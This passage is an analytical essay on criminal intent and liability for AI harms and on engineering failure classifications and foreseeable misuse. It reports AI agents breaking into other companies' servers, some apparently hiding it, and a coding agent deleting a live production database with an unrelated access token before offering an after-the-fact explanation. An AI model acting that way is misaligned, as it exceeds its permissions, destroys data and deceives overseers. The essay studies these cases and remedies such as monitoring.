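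The same report describes a Canadian case in which identifiable employees had much more specific knowledge of a danger. In February 2026 an attacker in British Columbia killed eight people. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account months earlier, and staff were worried enough to consider telling the police, but the company decided against it. It banned the account, and the user opened another. A prosecutor would still have to show that the employees had a legal duty to report the danger, because criminal law seldom punishes people for failing to prevent somebody else's crime.

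On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would make a company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime. Courts could impose heavy fines, payments to victims and a monitor, and could suspend the company's activities in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Without a special session, legislators can't consider the proposal before March 2027.

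"A chatbot cannot be charged," Uthmeier said, but the corporation behind it can. *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (The Capitolist, 2026) notes that his office did not specify how much knowledge or intent a prosecutor would have to prove. He has asked about executives' "intentionality" and how aware they were of the crimes (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*), so he evidently thinks their state of mind matters. If the eventual bill doesn't mention state of mind, Florida's judges may well read a fault requirement into it, as the Supreme Court did in *Morissette*.

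### Harm that nobody could have foreseen

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping uses less battery. It gallops into a child and hurts her. Nobody programmed the gallop, and the owner had never seen it before. Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap". The people involved couldn't predict or control what the machine had learned, so it seems unfair to hold any of them responsible.

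Legal scholars have called cases like this "negligence failures" because they don't fit even negligence, the lowest ordinary grade of fault. A system that learns from data can behave in ways that its programmers didn't specify and can't fully explain. Its faults may also come from several parties, such as a data supplier, a model developer and an installer, who each acted sensibly given what they knew.

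The size of the gap depends on how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a family because sunlight reflected off a roof confused its cameras. Nobody foresaw that particular reflection, though every engineer on the project foresaw that something might go wrong. If that vague expectation were enough, releasing any machine would be negligent. If the law required people to foresee the exact mechanism, releasing a learning machine would almost never be negligent. Courts usually take a middle position and ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

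Under that test, many apparent gaps in liability disappear. If a heavy toy can change how it moves around small children, its maker can foresee collisions even without foreseeing that the toy will gallop, and can limit its speed. Uber could foresee that its car might fail to recognise a pedestrian. Negligence probably fails only when the harm itself is of a new kind, and a careful developer can foresee that kind of harm once it has happened.

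A rule that excuses people who couldn't foresee a harm also gives them a reason to learn as little as possible about their own systems. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this problem. It protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself, and makes a government-authorised company responsible instead. The company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed. Prosecutors can then look for a person's lie or omission instead of trying to find a state of mind behind the car's driving.

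### Testing a program for intent

Some researchers have looked for the missing intention in the program itself. In *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms*, Hal Ashton adapts three legal concepts:

- *Direct intent*: the algorithm could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it.
- *Means-end intent*: the algorithm brings about one result as a step towards another that it directly intends.
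- *Oblique intent*: the algorithm doesn't aim at a result but foresees it as an almost certain side effect.

Ashton's purpose was mainly practical. Some acts are crimes only because of the intention behind them. A trader may lawfully cancel an order, for example, but may not mislead the market by placing one they intend to cancel. Without a definition of intent, nobody can instruct a self-taught trading algorithm to avoid such offences, or check whether it did.

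Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner turned a similar idea into a calculation in a 2018 paper on blameworthiness and intention. It compares the action that an agent chose with its alternatives, using the agent's own probabilities and preferences. To test whether the agent intended to affect some outcome, imagine that the outcome will turn out exactly as it would have under the chosen action, whatever the agent does. If an alternative is now at least as good, the outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting. In symbols, an agent that chose action *a* intended to affect outcome *O* if

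EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with *O* held as it would be under *a*),

where EU is expected utility, the average score the agent expects, and *a′* ranges over the alternatives. The full definition applies this to sets of outcomes and picks out the smallest sets that pass. A further condition identifies which value of the outcome the agent wanted.

Suppose an agent needs a file from a supplier's server. It can break in, which always works and always crashes the server, or it can ask for the file, which works 40 percent of the time whether or not the server is running. The agent gets 10 points for having the file and loses 1 point for the effort of breaking in. The crash doesn't affect its score. Breaking in is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking is worth an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent breaks in.

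| Outcome held fixed | Breaking in | Asking | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | (starting point) |
| The agent has the file | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| The agent is inside the server | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| The server crashes | 9 | 4 | No |

The agent would not have broken in if it were going to get the file anyway, so getting the file was a reason for breaking in. Being inside the server was also a reason, because the agent could take the file from there. The crash was not a reason, because the agent would still have broken in if the server were going to crash anyway. In Ashton's terms, the agent directly intended to get the file, intended the entry as a means, and obliquely intended the crash if it had predicted the crash. A human hacker with these preferences would have made the deliberate entry that the CFAA requires, without intending the damage.

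The test can't establish that the agent meant to enter *without permission*. The agent might have believed the server was part of an exercise, much as Morissette believed the bomb casings were abandoned scrap. To find out, a researcher would need to know whether the agent would have chosen differently if it had known who owned the server.

Language models don't come with a list of points and probabilities, so researchers have to infer their intentions from behaviour. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used a related definition to do this for trained agents and language models. The basic method is to change whether an outcome is already guaranteed and see whether the system still makes the same choice. The answer can depend on which alternatives the researcher offers and, with a language model, on the wording of the situation.

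A well-run test of this kind shows what a system's choice depends on. It doesn't show whether the system understands that anything is wrong, whether punishing it would make sense, or what the developer intended. Whoever gave the crash a score of zero may have been callous, or may never have thought about crashes. But if the developer ran the test before release and saw the result, they knew that the agent would break into servers when doing so raised its score, and a prosecutor could use that knowledge.

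### Proposals for filling the gap

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch seriously consider convicting an AI when no human is to blame and it has done something that would be a crime if a person did it. A conviction might deter careless developers, who would lose a valuable system, and it would publicly condemn what had happened to the victim. The obvious objection is that a program can't deserve punishment. Abbott and Sarch reply that the law already punishes companies, which have no feelings either. But a fine on a company hurts shareholders and managers, who can change how the company behaves. If a program has no such people behind it, punishing it only means deleting it. Abbott and Sarch ended up preferring more modest changes, such as new negligence offences and a named person responsible for each system.

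A less radical option is to attribute the machine's apparent intentions to the people who use it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent is a tool courts use to allocate responsibility and was never simply a description of someone's mental state. In one example, a Virginia farmer signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have convinced a reasonable buyer. Gervais and Nay would similarly let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to an identifiable human or company, without making the AI a legal person.

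That works well for contracts, which protect people who relied on what they saw. It is riskier in criminal law. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette* and point out that jurors usually infer intent from circumstances, but those jurors are drawing conclusions about a real mind, and the defendant can try to prove them wrong. If the law assigns an agent's purpose to its owner, the owner's actual beliefs become irrelevant. The trial judge in *Morissette* did something close to this. For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay favour a targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences, which avoids most of this problem because it punishes the decision to deploy a dangerous system. Vasquez was convicted of an offence of this type, though she was only the driver.

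Mukherjee and Chang propose using the machine's behaviour as evidence about people. Their framework, Operational Agency, treats a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A causal diagram then traces each contribution back to a developer, deployer or user. One of their examples involves copying that the user never requested, done by agents that can't be defendants. The user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates several smaller agents that copy protected material on a huge scale.

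Some of the three features are better evidence than others. Safety features reveal what people thought and cared about, because somebody chose to include them or leave them out. A system's goals are a much worse guide. A misaligned system by definition pursues something its developer did not intend, so its goals are least informative about the developer in the cases where courts most need help. OpenAI's models were clearly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but a jury could infer very little from that about what anyone at OpenAI wanted.

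In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should stop looking for intent and instead apply objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI. American libel law, for example, requires a public figure to prove that the publisher of a damaging story knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. That rule exists so that people won't be afraid to discuss public affairs, a fear that a program can't have. If a chatbot invented a damaging story about a politician, Ayres and Balkin would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and ask whether its makers had done enough to reduce the risk, such as by installing filters.

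This is probably the best approach to compensation. It is weaker in criminal law because the defendant is never the program. Ayres and Balkin themselves say that *mens rea* requirements protect human liberty, and the person facing prison for an agent's break-in would be an engineer or executive.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would rather prevent the agent from breaking the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that obey those duties even when users order them not to. The agents would have duties but no rights, so they would not be legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast them with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law when doing so is advantageous. They make their strongest case for government, where AI henchmen might carry out an abuse of power that human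 staff would refuse to take part in, and where legal immunities often make it hard to hold anyone liable afterwards. They suggest that government users might have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it.

O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate the objection that giving a machine duties is anthropomorphic. They answer that current systems can already read laws and reason about them, which is all their proposal needs. Reliability is a harder problem. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other people's computers even though neither company wanted them to. If an agent designed to follow the law breaks it, a court still has to decide whether its developer was careless, reckless or unlucky.

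### Crimes "if committed by a human"

California and New York have AI statutes that classify some AI conduct by whether it would be a crime if a human had committed it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and its conduct is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

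The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same test. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 referred more explicitly to states of mind, covering conduct that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human had committed it. Amendments in 2026 replaced this wording with California's list of crimes.

The list still brings in *mens rea*, because murder and theft both require a guilty state of mind. Suppose a model running a hospital's power supply turns it off, and 60 patients die. A person who did this by mistake would not be guilty of murder, but a person who did it to save electricity, knowing that the patients would die, very likely would be. To apply the statute, somebody has to decide which of these people to compare the model to. The model's records might show that it had predicted the deaths,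 and a test like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's might show whether they were part of its reason for acting. The statutes don't specify whether anyone should look at such evidence. A regulator could also ignore the model's reasoning and consider only whether the outward act looked like murder. This difficulty doesn't arise for cyberattacks, which are on the list whether or not a human would have been guilty of a crime.

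The answer matters little for the model, because neither law convicts it of anything. The hypothetical crime only helps define which dangers a developer must plan for and which events it must report. A developer that breaks these duties faces a civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation in California, and the government doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company had the state of mind required for murder. The thresholds are also very high. Slabe cites an analysis, published soon after OpenAI's disclosure, in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena found that the new state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

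## How do engineers classify failures, and does intent matter to them?

Engineers consider intent mainly to predict future failures and choose a remedy. A typing error, a badly judged shortcut and an act of sabotage can all cause the same overdose, but each needs a different defence. Engineers therefore classify states of mind differently from the *Model Penal Code*.

### Fault, error and failure

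*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, has been a standard reference since 2004. It uses "fault", "error" and "failure", which mean much the same in ordinary speech, for successive links in a causal chain. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is whatever investigators judge to have caused the error. A fault can lie dormant for years until a particular input activates it.

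In the invented dosing program, the fault is the rule that replaces any weight under 40 kilograms with 40. It has no effect when nurses enter adult weights. When a nurse enters 18, the program stores 40, and that wrong value is the error. The failure occurs when the screen shows more than twice the right dose. The wrong dose is then a fault in the larger system of the ward, and a pharmacist who catches it can prevent the ward's own failure, which would be giving the child that dose.

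An engineer can break this chain by deleting the rule, making the program reject low weights, or adding a second check. She can do any of these without finding out why the owner wrote the rule.

### Choices made without malice

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints with two options each, such as hardware or software. That allows 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. For faults that people introduce, they also ask about the person's objective, intent and competence. The dosing program's rule could belong to any of three classes, depending on what its owner was doing when she wrote it:

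| Class of fault | Meaning | In the dosing program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-deliberate | An unintended action that the person is unaware of | She means to type 4 kilograms and types 40 |
| Deliberate, non-malicious | An intended action that turns out to be a bad decision | She chooses 40 to catch typing errors, since the program is for adults |
| Malicious | An action whose objective is to cause harm | She chooses 40 in order to injure children |

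The everyday contrast between a bug and a crime leaves out the middle row, where the owner acted deliberately but meant no harm. According to Avižienis and colleagues, deliberate design faults of this kind generally result from trade-offs made to keep a system fast, make it easier to use or save money.

OpenAI's decision to lower its models' safeguards before the July 2026 tests fits this class. Anthropic and Meta blamed their own break-ins on wrong settings, which Avižienis and colleagues call configuration faults. These faults were probably non-deliberate. Most people would call all three "accidents".

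The middle class of faults is far too broad for a lawyer, though. Avižienis and colleagues describe people who did not realise at the time that their decision was a fault, but their definition excludes only malice. It therefore covers both the reckless owner, who understood the pharmacists' warnings, and the owner who never thought of children.

They put incompetence in its own category because some very harmful decisions come from people who lack the skill for the job they have taken on. A whole organisation can also be incompetent. Their example is the $1.5 billion wasted on a failed replacement for the American air traffic control system. Deciding whether incompetence caused a serious loss, they write, will probably require a board of inquiry or a court to judge whether there was professional malpractice.

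### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason sorted human errors by what the person had intended. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he asks whether the action went as planned and, if it did, whether the plan was adequate. His examples come from medicine:

- *Slip*: a doctor writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5.
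- *Lapse*: a nurse gives a dose late.
- *Mistake*: a doctor adjusts a dose with the wrong formula, or doesn't know that patients with kidney disease need an adjustment at all.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a *violation*, by contrast, as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason adds that violators usually intend to break the rule but not to cause the bad outcome, unless they are saboteurs or terrorists.

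British Rail, for example, forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. Some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment the wagons met and compressed the buffers. Shunters had to break the rule to do the job, and several died each year between the buffers. Reason recommends addressing violations by writing procedures that people can follow without losing time, rather than by increasing penalties. That makes sense for the shunters, but less for another group he describes, drivers who speed because they enjoy it.

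Penalties are even less useful against slips, since nobody chooses to make one. A better-designed form might stop a doctor from misplacing a decimal point, and training might help the doctor who didn't know about kidney disease. So Reason's classes are useful to an engineer even when all four people are equally blameless.

Some violators also misunderstand the danger. The operators at Chernobyl in 1986 shut down one safety system after another, apparently without understanding the basic physics of the reactor. James Reason calls such acts "misventions", short for mistaken circumventions. If he is right about the operators, they broke the rules on purpose but did not consciously risk an explosion, which makes them look more negligent than reckless.

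Reason also complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a terrible outcome must result from a terrible blunder. The *Model Penal Code* partly supports his complaint, since the negligent owner of the dosing program risks a felony charge only if the girl dies.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Accident investigators sometimes find that no part broke. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander in *Engineering a Safer World*. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during its descent, they produced brief false signals, which was normal for that equipment. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and software had both worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

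Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are separate properties. Making the legs more dependable or programming the same specification more carefully would not have saved the lander. In her view, nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the twenty years before the book came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She cites a study of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Most of the hazardous errors came from wrong requirements or misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

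After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have accidents. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned and are so tightly coupled that trouble in one part spreads before anyone understands it. He thought people should not build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that this is too pessimistic because Perrow examined only one remedy, redundancy, which makes systems more complex. Redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added as an extra safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling between parts, and they can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.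 Dulac and colleagues concede that tight coupling often makes a system more efficient, so someone still has to decide how much efficiency to give up for safety.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found mismatched login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the live data. The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters that had no record of their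 bookings.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once. The token had the widest access Railway offers, and the command also made the backups look unavailable. Avižienis and colleagues would call these dormant faults, which the agent's command activated.

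Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete anything, so his part was non-deliberate. Immediate deletion may have been a deliberate choice, because automated scripts had always relied on Railway to carry out valid commands. But Abdelwahab also calls this a "legacy" route into the system, so perhaps nobody reconsidered it when the website got its undo period.

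Whether Railway's system failed depends on the definition. The request carried a valid token, and the system did what its designers had built it to do. Leveson would say a component that meets its requirements has not failed. Avižienis and colleagues also count a system as failing when it follows a specification that did not adequately describe its purpose. Railway's system probably failed in that sense, since most customers would say a cloud host is for keeping data. Either way, a more reliable system would have been even more likely to carry out the deletion.

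The agent is harder to classify because Reason devised his categories for people. The command did what the agent was trying to do, so the deletion was not a slip. It looks most like a mistake made in an unfamiliar situation. When Crane asked it to explain, the agent said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not read Railway's documentation.

Crane also treats the deletion as a violation, because the agent listed the rules it had broken. However, the rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, and the deletion was not a git command. The "confession" is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation from the record of a conversation, whatever caused the behaviour.

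The two men disagree about the token as well. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation or environment. Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens, including some limited to a single environment, but admits that customers could easily end up with more access than they needed. He doesn't describe the kind Crane needed, which could manage web addresses but not delete data.

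OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes the event as an AI incident because it harmed PocketOS and its customers. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that Railway had also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software. In Perrow's terms, Railway loosened the coupling between a bad command and a permanent loss. The delay protects customers equally well whether a human or an AI agent issues the command by mistake.

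### Why accident investigators set blame aside

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the international rules for investigating air accidents, states that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This is partly because pilots and mechanics who fear punishment are less likely to describe what they did. Leveson also writes that people looking for somebody to blame tend to stop looking as soon as they find a suitable person.

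She gives the example of a DC-10 that lost a cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, in June 1972. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and took the control cables with it, but the pilot managed to land. Investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the event entirely on the baggage handler who had closed the door. In March 1974, the cargo door of another DC-10 came off near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

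Blame also tends to depend on who assigns it and whether the event caused losses. Leveson cites research in which people high in an organisation usually blamed accidents on workers, while those lower down blamed the organisation. In other data, investigators mostly gave technical explanations for near misses but blamed operators more often when similar events caused losses.

But protecting people who report incidents can distort the evidence too. In a NASA study of nine years of helicopter incident reports, breaches of aviation rules were by far the largest category. The researchers thought this might be because people who reported a breach could gain immunity from penalties.

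Software companies have adopted a similar practice, the "blameless post-mortem", which John Allspaw helped popularise in 2012 while at the online marketplace Etsy. After an outage, the engineers involved describe what they saw and did without fear of punishment, and reviewers assume that each action made sense to the person at the time. Abdelwahab's article has much the same tone, describing Railway's process for creating tokens as unclear rather than blaming a customer for choosing carelessly.

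### Just culture and decisions at the top

"No blame" has limits even in aviation. Annex 13 keeps safety investigations separate from prosecutions but doesn't forbid prosecutions. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines a "just culture" as one in which front-line staff and others are not punished for conduct in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

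These exceptions bring back something like *mens rea*. Taken literally, "wilful violation" would include the shunter who stood between the wagons because he could not do his job otherwise. Many organisations therefore apply a substitution test, which asks whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in his position. If so, punishing the shunter achieves little, because his replacement will do the same.

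Critics object that this approach can protect the people in charge. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Managers had earlier refused a request for warning lights because of the expense, though the company later fitted them to other ferries for a few hundred pounds each. A safety report can truthfully list the missing lights as a contributing factor, alongside the shallow water and the crew's working hours, but listing them this way makes a decision by particular managers look like a feature of the ship.

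The objection is a good one, but blame also has a poor record of reaching senior managers. The ferry company's manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990, when English law still allowed a company to be convicted only if someone senior enough to represent it was guilty. McDonnell Douglas blamed a baggage handler, and no-blame rules played no part in that. It probably matters more whether investigators are independent and keep asking questions when the answers lead to management.

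This is a weakness of blameless reviews in software, because the company usually investigates itself. Abdelwahab doesn't explain who at Railway knew that deletions by software lacked the website's undo period, or how long they had known. Crane says users had been asking for more limited tokens for years, but Railway's chief executive responded to news of the deletion by writing that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", which suggests he was surprised. Engineers could fix the undo period without finding out who knew about the problem, but a court trying to establish recklessness would have to consider it.

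### When somebody wants the system to fail

Intent matters most to engineers when they have an adversary. Suppose two independent safeguards each miss one dangerous command in 1,000. If commands go wrong at random, about one dangerous command in a million will get past both. That estimate no longer holds when an attacker searches for a command that both will miss. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious fault that comes from outside the system. An attack can do damage only if the system already contains a fault that lets it succeed, called a *vulnerability*, which may result from a well-meant decision to save money or make the system easier to use.

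With AI, the adversary may be the system. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical work. They divide the risks into four areas, partly by who has bad intent and partly by what the AI system knows. Variations on the PocketOS deletion show how the areas differ:

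| Area | Source of the harm | A version of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A dismissed employee orders the agent to wipe the database |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The agent recognises the live database and deletes it anyway to finish its task |
| Mistakes | The system doesn't know that its actions will cause harm | The agent takes the live data for test data |
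| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | Competition pushes a whole industry to connect agents to live data before anyone has built safeguards |

If the agent's explanation was accurate, the real deletion was a mistake. Crane's complaint that companies are connecting agents to live systems faster than they can make them safe is about a structural risk. Shah and colleagues accept that the areas overlap and don't cover everything, but chose them because each calls for different defences.

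These engineers use "knowingly" much more loosely than a criminal lawyer would. They apply it to a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias, and to one whose training has taught it to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. The looser definition is reasonable for engineers, who have to stop the behaviour whether or not the model understands it in a human sense. But under that definition, a finding of misalignment would not show that an AI system had a guilty mind, let alone that its developer did.

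The 2026 break-ins probably fall into more than one area. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done, which suggests that they knew, in some sense, that they were acting against their developer's wishes. Anthropic had told its models that their test environments had no internet connection. The models may therefore have taken real companies' systems for part of the exercise, which would make those break-ins mistakes.

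Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Their argument concerns harm to humanity as a whole, so it doesn't cover harm to a single business such as a car-rental firm. For misalignment, they would treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, restrict its access and monitor what it does. Railway's 48-hour delay works well when an agent deletes data by mistake, because the data's owner will soon notice that it is gone. A misaligned agent, or a thief with a stolen token, might hide the deletion until the 48 hours had passed.

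## What is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and how do engineers work it out?

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of a product in a way that its maker did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. People stand on chairs, prop open fire doors and throw away manuals unread. A product designed only for people who follow the instructions can injure those who don't, so safety standards require designers to plan for both.

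The basic definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of a product or system "in a way not intended by the supplier" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". This includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which sets out principles for the committees that write safety standards. The previous edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), already included the idea.

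### Four standards and a law

Machine designers have the most concrete list of predictable misbehaviour, in Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), an identical national edition of the international standard ISO 12100. The list includes carelessness, reflex reactions when a machine jams, pressure to keep a machine running, and taking the "line of least resistance", as British Rail's shunters did when they stood between moving wagons. Machine makers in the European Union must by law consider such behaviour, according to KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a short guide from a German body that deals with workplace safety in standards. A draft revision of ISO 12100, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

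ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), uses almost the same definition but adds that the misuse "can be intentional or unintentional".

The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers driving systems that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't make out the road. It distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can itself cause the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a city and the car doesn't react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or an accident more severe, as when a driver falls asleep instead of supervising the car.

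In one of the standard's examples, a car steers itself on motorways while a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. Someone is hurt only if the driver stops paying attention, the camera misses this, and the steering also goes wrong. The standard treats the camera's failure as a shortcoming of the car, separate from the driver's misuse. Kevin Aziz Riad's fatal crash, which happened more than two years before the standard came out, fits this pattern quite well, given the defect in the Tesla system that was supposed to keep drivers attentive.

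| Standard or law | Covers | Operative words | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | All products and systems | "readily predictable human behaviour" | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Standards Malaysia (ISO 12100) | Machinery | "in a way not intended by the designer" | Covers shortcuts and the defeating of safeguards |
| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | "can be intentional or unintentional" | Included |
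| ISO 21448 | Automated driving | "not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider" | Excluded if the user alters the system, means harm or clearly violates the intended use |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(13) | AI systems | "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" | Not mentioned in the definition |

The AI Act's addition matters when no person chooses the misuse. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent sends every new patient's details to the adult-only dosing program, and some of the patients are children. Nobody decided to use an adult program on a child. Under the older definitions, an engineer would have to trace the event to predictable human behaviour, such as a technician connecting the two systems without checking, but under the Act the interaction between the systems is enough.

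### The procedure

Suppose the owner of the invented dosing firm replaces her program with an AI assistant. It no longer has the rule that turned every low weight into 40 kilograms, but her engineers trained and tested it only on adults' records. They would then work through roughly these steps, which combine Guide 51 with the medical standards:

1. *State the intended use.* Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), an identical edition of the international guidance on ISO 14971, includes the patients' age group, the kind of user and the setting. Here the statement might be "dose calculation for adults, by doctors and nurses, in hospitals".
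2. *List predictable departures from it.* A nurse may use the assistant for a child because the ward has nothing else, type pounds instead of kilograms, or accept a dose without checking it.
3. *Estimate the risk of each.* Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be.
4. *Reduce any risk that is too high.* Designers first try to remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings.
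5. *Monitor the product after release*, and repeat the earlier steps when something new turns up.

The second step depends on finding out what people really do. The guidance recommends watching users in simulated conditions, which can reveal that they routinely ignore the instructions because of a poor working culture or an unclear procedure. Engineers can also read complaints and accident reports about similar products. But ISO/IEC Guide 51 warns that a lack of past incidents does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

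Designers don't have to list every conceivable misuse. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, says that a diabetic who shares a single-use lancet with relatives is foreseeably misusing it, even though the instructions forbid sharing. But it says the maker of a disposable general-purpose scalpel could not reasonably foresee a surgeon trying it out in experimental microsurgery on nerves, because that use is so unusual. The institute adds that once a misuse has happened, the maker should treat it as foreseeable. That seems too strict for a freak event, but it is a sensible rule for anything that a second user might have the same reason to do.

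Foreseeability can also vary by market, as Agarwal, who writes about medical device risk, points out. A hospital with a children's pharmacist may never use the dosing assistant for a child, while a rural clinic might do so every day.

The fourth step puts warnings last because they depend on the user. A hazard that the designer has removed will probably stay removed, but guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Machine designers must also consider whether a safeguard slows down production, is hard to use or seems pointless, since any of these gives the operator a reason to defeat it. Similarly, if a coding agent asks permission before every command, a programmer who has approved two hundred harmless commands that day will probably look for the setting that approves them all.

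### Five missed errors a month

All the figures in this example are invented. Hospitals use the dosing assistant for 50,000 consultations a month, and 2 percent of these concern children. The assistant suggests a wrong dose in 5 percent of the children's consultations, and clinicians catch 90 percent of the wrong doses. The number of errors that nobody catches each month is

50,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.90) = 5.

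The three percentages correspond to the elements of probability in Guide 51, which are exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Severity is a separate factor. If one uncaught error in 20 causes lasting injury, the assistant will injure about three children a year.

These errors affect one consultation in 10,000, so a nurse could use the assistant for years without seeing one. But the firm can add up consultations from every hospital. If the errors occur independently, the chance of a month without any across all of them is less than 1 percent.

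Engineers can use the same arithmetic to compare remedies. A clinician who cannot use the assistant must work out the dose by hand. Suppose clinicians get 1 percent of children's doses wrong this way, and colleagues again catch 90 percent of the errors.

| Measure | Children's consultations still using the assistant | Uncaught errors a month, including those made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5.0 |
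| An "adults only" warning, which half the clinicians heed | 500 | 3.0 |
| A screen that blocks patients under 18, which clinicians override one time in ten | 100 | 1.4 |
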